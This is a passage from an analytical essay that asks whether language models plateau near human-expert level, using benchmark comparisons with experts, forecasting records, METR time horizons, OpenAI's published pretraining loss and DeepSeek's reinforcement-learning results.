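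The doctors' scores in both experiments came from older studies, so the graders could not mix the doctors' answers with the model's and mark them blind. This is another reason to give the emergency cases more weight.

### Biologists with a week and a search engine

Skilled people do badly on many tests because they have to answer from memory or in a hurry. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) removed most of those handicaps in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. They gave nine people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science about a week to answer a set of questions. The participants could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and earned $3 to $12 a question depending on their performance.

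The system they competed against, PaperQA2, lets a language model use tools to search scientific papers, rank passages, follow citations and draft an answer. It can change its search terms if the first search finds little. The researchers tried several underlying models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus, none of which had reasoning training.

The test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer should appear in the body of one paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. The researchers threw out questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Both sides could also reply that they had too little information, which makes two different scores possible:

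| | PaperQA2 | Nine biologists, average |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (right answers as a share of questions attempted) | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 66.0% | 67.7% |

PaperQA2 had higher precision than the biologists and about the same accuracy. It left 21.9% of the questions unanswered, compared with about 8% for the biologists, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and they got about 24% wrong. That is an advantage for someone who would act on a wrong answer, but not for someone who can check every answer and wants as many leads as possible.

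The researchers tuned PaperQA2 partly on these questions, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check, they wrote 101 new questions after finishing most of the engineering, and PaperQA2's accuracy on them was not significantly different.

They also had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes and compared statements from these with statements from Wikipedia. Experts who didn't know which source each statement came from judged that 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements were supported by their citations, compared with 71.2% of Wikipedia's. This is a weaker comparison with experts because Wikipedia's volunteers may not be specialists and weren't paid to get these articles right.

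### The average expert or the best one

Averages hide how much experts differ. The biologists' precision had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and their accuracy one of 11.9. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine people will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean:

$$73.8 + 1.5 \times 9.6 \approx 88\%, \qquad 67.7 + 1.5 \times 11.9 \approx 86\%$$

On that estimate, the best biologist beat PaperQA2 slightly on precision and by 20 points on accuracy. Each biologist answered only some of the questions, so part of the spread was luck, and the best biologist's true scores were probably lower. Even so, "superhuman" in the paper's title fits a comparison with the average participant much better than one with the best.

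Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. About 40 people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists, competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not generative AI. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini attempted the same problems.

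| Who | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Best team | 26% | 6 |
| All teams together | 35% | 8 |

Whether the model outscored the human teams depends on which human score is used. It beat the average team by less than one problem and lost to the best team by one. It did even worse against all the teams combined, because it solved no problem that every team had missed.

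None of these human scores is obviously the right one. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so a well-chosen team would probably beat the average. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives people up to eight attempts against the model's one. Epoch AI adjusted the results for the easier mix of problems in the full collection, which raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full collection, so the adjustment isn't reliable.

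Time also affects how fair the comparison is. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes on each problem. Contestants who answered a survey reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite one, but a team that divided its time evenly would have had less than 12 minutes for each. Epoch AI thinks people might do substantially better with more time. In GPQA, the budget allowed experts roughly 15 minutes a question, while the outsiders chose to spend more than twice as long.

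### An expert in which subject?

GPQA's creator says that experts scored 65% on it partly because even people in the same subfield can know different things. An exam that gives everyone the same questions therefore favours a model, which has been trained on text about all the topics covered.

Test designers can avoid this by giving each expert only questions that match their expertise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the human score on the *Human Pathogen Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous microbes, comes from such subsets. This makes it harder for the model to outscore the experts. But the model and the experts then answer different sets of questions, so the difficulty of the subsets can affect the gap between their scores.

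Comparisons on a related set, the Virology Capabilities Test, can depend heavily on the form of the questions. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the 172 that require an image, so its results cover only the other 107. A high score on those would not show that a model could replace a virologist who has to interpret slides.

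Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer easily write short, text-only, easily graded tests on which human experts still outscore models. Relaxing one of those conditions can restore a human lead. Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, and people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. The task requires no expert training, so outscoring experts on text questions does not mean that models outperform people on every easier task.

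Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a test-taker can sometimes find the answer by elimination. One GPQA expert admitted to working through long calculations on a question that could have been answered by checking the options against two conditions. Free-response questions prevent this, but grading them requires judgement. Brodeur and colleagues' two graders agreed only moderately on o1-preview's total scores for the six diagnostic cases.

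Reports often leave out the details needed to judge whether these comparisons are fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated how long people had to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the researchers recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the model's. OpenAI's announcement of o1 describes its GPQA experts only as people with PhDs, which would fall well short of that standard.

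### Recall or reasoning?

Someone already knew the answer to every question in GPQA before any model saw it, so a model could outscore each expert by remembering what thousands of other specialists had written. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* likewise argues that the test shows information retrieval beyond the level of existing search engines, and that people wrongly describe it as a test of reasoning.

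The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath covers so many fields that no mathematician can be at the frontier of all of them. Epoch AI thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full collection if breadth of knowledge counted. For the contest, it chose problems that needed less background or matched the contestants' knowledge, and most of the model's lead disappeared.

GPQA's non-experts failed even with web access, but this shows only that the answers weren't on an easily found page. Someone outside the field may not know which words to search for, or may not recognise the answer when they see it. A model trained on the specialist literature doesn't have that problem.

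OpenAI's scores by subject are better evidence. Between GPT-4o and o1, the score rose by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. If GPQA tested only memory, training a model to reason should have made little difference in any subject. A large gain in physics, where problems often need several steps of calculation, is what one would expect if many of the questions require working out. (OpenAI could also have trained o1 on more physics text, but that would not explain why its scores kept improving when it spent longer thinking.)

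LitQA2 addresses the objection by using answers so obscure that a model is unlikely to remember them. Models without a search tool did worse than nearly all the systems that had one, so PaperQA2's result doesn't come from wide recall. But the test still mostly measures whether a system can find facts in papers that people have already discovered.

The medical cases come closer to new questions. The six diagnostic cases were never made public, so that nobody could memorise them. On 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis 79.8% of the time for cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of the time for later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The emergency patients' records came from a hospital rather than a textbook. The model had to apply known medicine to a person it had not read about, as doctors mostly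 do, but it did not have to discover a disease. BrainBench came closer still to new questions, since its answers came from new experiments.

### Which wins came without reasoning training

Only models without reasoning training can say much about what pretraining alone achieves. The results divide quite sharply along this line.

| Test | System | Reasoning training | System's score | Experts' score |
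|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4 | No | 39% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | No | 50.6% | just under 70% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | Yes | 77.3% | just under 70% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 96.3% | just under 70% |
| Six unreleased diagnostic cases | GPT-4 | No | 92% | 74% |
| Five cases on treatment decisions | GPT-4 | No | 42% | 34% |
| Five cases on treatment decisions | o1-preview | Yes | 86% | 34% |
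| Emergency diagnosis at triage | o1 | Yes | 65.8% | 48.1% and 54.4% |
| LitQA2, precision | PaperQA2 | No, but with search tools | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| FrontierMath contest | o4-mini | Yes | 22% | 19% (average team) |

The models marked "No" had already gone through ordinary post-training, including RL from human feedback, so they were not base models. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after that stage and found almost no difference on multiple-choice exams. The "No" models' scores are therefore probably a fair guide to what they learned in pretraining, at least on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

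On GPQA, GPT-4 scored 26 points below the experts and GPT-4o about 19 points below, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. Cotton-Barratt's prediction allows for this, and so does Silver and Sutton's if the rewards came from checking answers. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is therefore evidence against the everyday claim that language models would plateau near human level, but not against a ceiling on base models.

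In medicine, GPT-4 outscored the doctors before reasoning models existed. On the cases about treatment, the median score was 34% for doctors with ordinary resources, 41% for doctors using GPT-4, and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Five cases are too few to establish such a small lead, but the emergency study, which used real patients, had a similar result. GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training, did consistently better than the two attending physicians, though not as well as o1.

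## Did progress slow as models came close to human level?

Cotton-Barratt predicted that base models would improve more slowly once they neared peak human performance. Because this prediction is about how fast models improve, no single high score can confirm or refute it. Testing it takes several years of measurements on a scale that doesn't itself flatten out, and most of the tests used between 2020 and 2025 do.

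### Forecasts of test scores

In 2020, Finnveden plotted the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss, drew a trend line for each group of tests, and used OpenAI's formula to convert loss into computation. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost about $1 billion at the time. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach those scores by the time they used 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's computation.

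By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used only about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, up from GPT-3's 79.3% and almost level with people. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 87.5%, up from 77.7% but still below the human 94%. The forecast therefore predicted progress that was too slow on HellaSwag and may have been about right on WinoGrande. Developers had also learned to get more from each unit of computation, but Finnveden had allowed for only about a tenfold gain from this.

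A more famous forecast concerned MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% of a sample right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model got 6.9%. The researchers wrote that if the trend continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%.

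The scores of the GPT-2 models roughly reproduce that number. After fine-tuning, the version with 100 million parameters scored 5.4% and the version with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. The remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases:

$$1.5\times 10^{9}\times 10^{26}\approx 10^{35}$$

About a year later, Google's Minerva scored 33.6% with 540 billion parameters, and 50.3% when the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) describes how they took PaLM, an existing model of the same size that scored 8.8%, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages, preserving the formulas that ordinary web cleaning often destroys. Minerva was not trained with reinforcement learning, so its whole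 improvement came from predicting text.

Hendrycks and colleagues' statement was not strictly wrong, since it was about scaling *alone* and Minerva also changed the training data. But it made a score of 40% look unattainable, because they had fitted a straight line to scores near zero, where even a large improvement in ability changes the score very little.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both MATH and MMLU, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest on the two tests in 2021. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best results were 50.3% and 67.5%. The best published MATH score had been 6.9%, below the forecast, until Minerva appeared in the last two days of the month. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025.

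Steinhardt added his own forecasts in 2022. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus were both well calibrated, but Hypermind's contestants had again underestimated the MMLU score. People could evidently forecast these scores fairly well after one surprise.

All these missed forecasts underestimated progress. They are stronger evidence against general pessimism about scaling than against a slowdown near peak human performance, because most of the progress took place well below expert level, where Cotton-Barratt expected the trend to continue.

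### Why tests flatten near human level

Suppose a model's chance of answering a question depends on its ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The second column below shows the model's scores if every question has difficulty 0 and the model's ability rises by one unit a year. The third column shows its scores if the answer key is also wrong for 6% of the questions, so that answering those correctly earns nothing.

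| Ability | Score with a perfect key | Score with 6% of the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 83% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |

Ability improves by the same amount every year, but the yearly gain in score shrinks from more than 20 points to about 3. Someone looking only at the scores would think the model had hit a limit.

Wrong answer keys limit how high a model can score on MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck thousands of questions and estimated that about 6.5% contain an error. A model that knew everything might therefore score only about 94%, though not every error would lower its score. The estimated score for experts was 89.8%, so model scores were bound to level off just above expert level, whether or not the models had reached any limit of their own.

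Many other tests have the same defect. People write the questions and answers, and test designers usually discard questions that experts can't agree on, so the maximum score is close to what good experts can achieve. Both an imitation ceiling and an ordinary exam would therefore produce a plateau near human level, which makes the slowdown on MMLU after GPT-4 very weak evidence for a ceiling.

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests of different difficulty into one scale. The method assumes that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the scores together. Models that took some of the same tests make it possible to place easy and hard tests on the same scale. When the best models score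 near the maximum on one test, harder tests can still separate them.

### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its list of record scores includes GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 in March 2026. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the slower trend before April 2024 depends partly on them.

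A fuller analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used data from 2023 onwards and compared four measures of progress:

- the ECI itself;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete;
- an index built from several mathematics tests, from school competitions to FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

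The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Others included a quadratic, an exponential, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's forecast error over the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. To test whether the best curve had won by luck, it removed observations and checked whether a different curve did better. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large companies, and the broad conclusions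 stayed the same.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't establish an exact growth rate or show whether the acceleration is continuing.

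Progress on WeirdML V2 fitted a single straight line. On this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, which is unlike the work that developers had recently trained models to do. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration might not have been detectable.

The choice of curves could have biased the study against finding a slowdown. The researchers constrained most of the eight to be straight or bend upwards. But two could have shown a slower second phase: the pair of lines, and a line with one bend at whatever date fits best. In the pair, the line for reasoning models was the steeper one.

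On the measures where progress sped up, it did so at about the time o1 passed OpenAI's recruited experts on GPQA, in September 2024. The everyday version of the ceiling predicts a slowdown at that point. The result doesn't contradict Cotton-Barratt's version, which exempts reinforcement learning. The next section covers how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The result may not apply to every skill. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI says progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. The three measures also share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

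The industry-wide trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, separates the ECI record by developer. In that breakdown, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR also found the later change but cautioned that its cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Neither company's record shows progress slowing near expert level.

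### METR's time horizons

METR avoids the problem of a maximum score by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff paid skilled people to do a range of mostly software tasks and recorded how long successful attempts took. They then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model would have a 50% chance of completing.

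The calculation fits an S-shaped curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model had an even chance of success on tasks that would take a person that long, not that it worked for almost five hours itself.

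METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2, which could manage tasks of about two seconds. There were already signs of a faster trend from 2024, but only six models to base it on. With more models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. The difference is large over a year:

$$2^{12/7}\approx 3.3, \qquad 2^{12/3.5}\approx 10.8$$

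Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon nearly six times as long, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told reporters that the researchers "weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

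An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both analyses found that progress sped up, but the size of the acceleration depends on which models an analysis includes and when it dates the break in the trend.

A re-analysis of METR's data suggests that some of the speed of early progress was misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks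 to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models' time horizons grew faster than their ability between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the models were crossing the easy stretch. The rise from 50 minutes to almost 5 hours came after that stretch, so it is better evidence that progress was fast.

The human times are uncertain too. People failed some tasks, only a few people attempted others, and METR had to estimate some times without any successful attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any statement that a model can do "five-hour tasks".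 The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that test tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam takes internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compares them with forecasts extrapolated from the ECI and METR's trend. The forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

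The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions about jobs directly from time horizons. It doesn't show that progress slowed near human level, because progress on messy work could have been slower from the start. A few months of company data are also too few to show a slowdown.

No particular time horizon marks human level, because time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, and the best expert wouldn't necessarily fail a longer task. By late 2026, suitable tasks for measuring time horizons were also running short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

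### The reports that pretraining had stalled

All these measures include post-training. The reports of late 2024 were about pretraining, so they bear more directly on the imitation ceiling.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting disappointing returns. Sutskever, who by then had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. He was talking about a shortage of data rather than a limit on what models can learn from people, so he hadn't reversed his 2023 position.

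Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the faster trend on the ECI began in 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. Progress could have sped up even if they were right, because developers were starting to get large gains from other kinds of training.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far and had no reasoning training. Developers paid 30 times as much for each token of input as they did for GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

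| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people because a much cheaper model did better on both tests, but its gains over GPT-4o were large. On GPQA it improved by 18 points and scored slightly higher than the experts OpenAI recruited, who got just under 70%. That lead is about three questions out of 198, so the result is close to a tie. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training data, and text from reasoning models may have contributed to the gains. But if language models had hit a ceiling at GPT-4o's level, GPT-4.5 would not have improved this much.

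Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models leads to the same conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with just over 0.90 and 127 for GPT-4o. More pretraining still made models more capable, though OpenAI could gain more per dollar by spending elsewhere.

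### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until November 2026, people outside the large companies had little evidence except such comparisons and anonymous reports. Pachocki then published OpenAI's log-perplexity for its base models since GPT-3.5. The table includes Kaplan's more exact figures for some models, and the last column shows each figure as perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
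|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.4 |
| Later models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 |

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to these data, with slopes of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. These slopes correspond to perplexity falling by about 2% a year and then about 14% a year. The researchers left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so it didn't cause the steeper slope.

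The first line combines two quite different periods. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, a gain that would take more than three and a half years at a slope of 0.022 per year. After that, OpenAI's main models barely improved for nearly three years, so the anonymous reports of late 2024 were largely right about OpenAI.

The size of the later acceleration is uncertain for several reasons. Because the test text is OpenAI's own code, training on more or better code can lower the number without making a model better at law or biology. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and unless the figures correct for that, they can't show exactly how much the model improved at that step.

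The location and sharpness of the bend also depend on the fit. METR later gave a range of about four to ten times faster instead of a single figure of seven, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper slope is based on less than a year of models. Raschka would have preferred the chart to show training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis, because plotting by date can't separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets.

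METR's researchers also noticed that the ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching break in early 2026. If lower loss always meant proportionally more ability, both indices should have turned upwards. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens when they reason at length. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly at this before 2026 and mainly at prediction afterwards, which would have kept the combined trend fairly steady. Techkoll reports that METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a research note that was reviewed less than METR's full reports.

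### A stall at one company

At first glance, the slow period from 2023 to 2025 resembles the slowdown Cotton-Barratt predicted. It began with GPT-4, which scored close to strong exam candidates in many subjects, and it affected base models while systems with more training kept improving.

Three other facts make an imitation ceiling a poor explanation. GPT-4.5, the only much larger model OpenAI trained in those years, lowered the loss. Anthropic's models learned from much the same human writing, yet Techkoll reports that METR found Kaplan's loss curve for them kept declining while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Each company uses its own test text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. And in 2026 OpenAI's loss began falling quickly again, which a fixed limit would not allow.

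gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary account. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that the bend in METR's chart could simply be OpenAI fixing its problems, applying the research it had saved up and then using computing power that had become available in the meantime.

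This account fits the dates well, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. If it's right, the rapid fall in loss in 2026 is weaker evidence about the future, because a company can only catch up once. But catching up may not be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

The 2026 results show that pretraining loss had not reached its limit. They are weaker evidence about skill, because the prediction was about what base models can do, and OpenAI has not published expert-test scores for the base models behind the new figures. Those models may also have been trained on text written by reasoning models. The results therefore remove the best apparent example of a plateau, but they don't show that training on human text alone took models past the best experts.

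### Why loss has no mark for human level

OpenAI's chart has no line marking human level, which makes the prediction harder to judge. Measuring people's log-perplexity on the same text would give such a line, but Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting text than even small models. The line would lie far above GPT-3.5, and every model on the chart would count as superhuman, including some that could not reliably do school mathematics.

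The lowest possible loss is also a poor marker of human level. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong, because writers could often have chosen another word. The loss that remains is the entropy of the text, $H$. A model that reached it would know exactly how likely every writer was to choose every word, which no person knows. Nobody has measured $H$ for OpenAI's code.

One approach tries to connect the gap above $H$ to human performance through a Turing test. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains it. An ideal judge reads text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. On average, each token written by a person gives the judge $L-H$ units of evidence, where $L$ is the model's loss. If the judge wants odds of $r$ to 1 before deciding, the number of tokens needed is about

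$$n \approx \frac{\ln r}{L-H}$$

With odds of 100 to 1 and a gap of 0.1, the judge needs about 46 tokens to catch the model. Halving the gap doubles that to 92. A model with a small enough gap could produce an entire scientific paper before the judge caught it. Liu used a scaling law to calculate that training such a model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

But an ideal judge could identify a model's writing even when it contains no errors, for example because it uses slightly too many semicolons or cites the wrong kind of paper for the author it is imitating. Passing this test would require imitating people almost perfectly, and a model could do excellent science long before it could do that. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity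 of about 0.76, with no sign that their writing had become indistinguishable from a mathematician's.

Loss tracks ability fairly closely across models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with their ability to compress text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Researchers can use a relationship like this to rank models, but they can place people on the scale only through benchmark scores, so all the problems with tests that have a maximum near expert level still apply.

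The relationship between loss and ability also varies by skill, since loss can fall through better guesses at names alone. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky as writing of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace METR measured for 2026, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months, but loss alone doesn't indicate what those abilities will be.

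## How much of the gain since 2024 comes from reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed, so better text prediction can't explain most of that progress. Cotton-Barratt, Silver and Sutton had all exempted some forms of reinforcement learning (RL) from the limits they predicted. The more of the gain came from RL, the weaker the recent scores are as evidence against a ceiling on base models.

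### One base model before and after

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the cleanest case because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model and tested it throughout training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each and went through the whole problem set 1.6 times. The model attempted each problem 16 times per pass, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at about 208,000 different problems.

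Memorization probably doesn't explain the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad for school pupils, held after the base model's training data cutoff.

But the 62-point gain has several sources. DeepSeek rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, so part of the early improvement may just be the model learning to put its answer where the checker could read it. The model's answers also got much longer. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

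The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that DeepSeek had made from the same base model, already scored 39.2% on the AIME. R1-Zero scored only 39 points higher than that.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.8% |
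| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero was far better at mathematics and science problems, no better on MMLU, and much worse at following instructions. This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check.

Neither starting point (the base model or the chat model) shows what a model can achieve by imitating people alone. DeepSeek added no synthetic text to the base model's training data, but it noticed that some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The chat model also learned partly from an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model.

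RL improved weaker base models less. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, lists AIME scores of 47.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Base after RL and 71.0% for R1-Zero, the figure DeepSeek first published. In *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a much smaller model's AIME score rose only from 0.7% after 100 steps of RL to 1.5% after 1,000. These training runs differed in more than the base model, but they give reason to doubt that RL generally adds 62 points.

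Alibaba's model scored much higher, 72.6%, when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers from R1, the finished version of the reasoning model. This fine-tuning involved no RL, but R1 had itself been trained with RL. The gain can therefore be attributed to RL only if training done on a different model counts.

### Converting the gain into pretraining compute

Points on one test are hard to compare with points on another. In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI instead asked how much more pretraining computation, or compute, would have produced the same improvement, a measure called the compute-equivalent gain.

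They first took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $S$ that converts pretraining compute into a test score. They then found the point on the curve that matched the reasoning model's score $s$, and divided the compute at that point by the compute $C$ that the developer had actually used to pretrain the ordinary model:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

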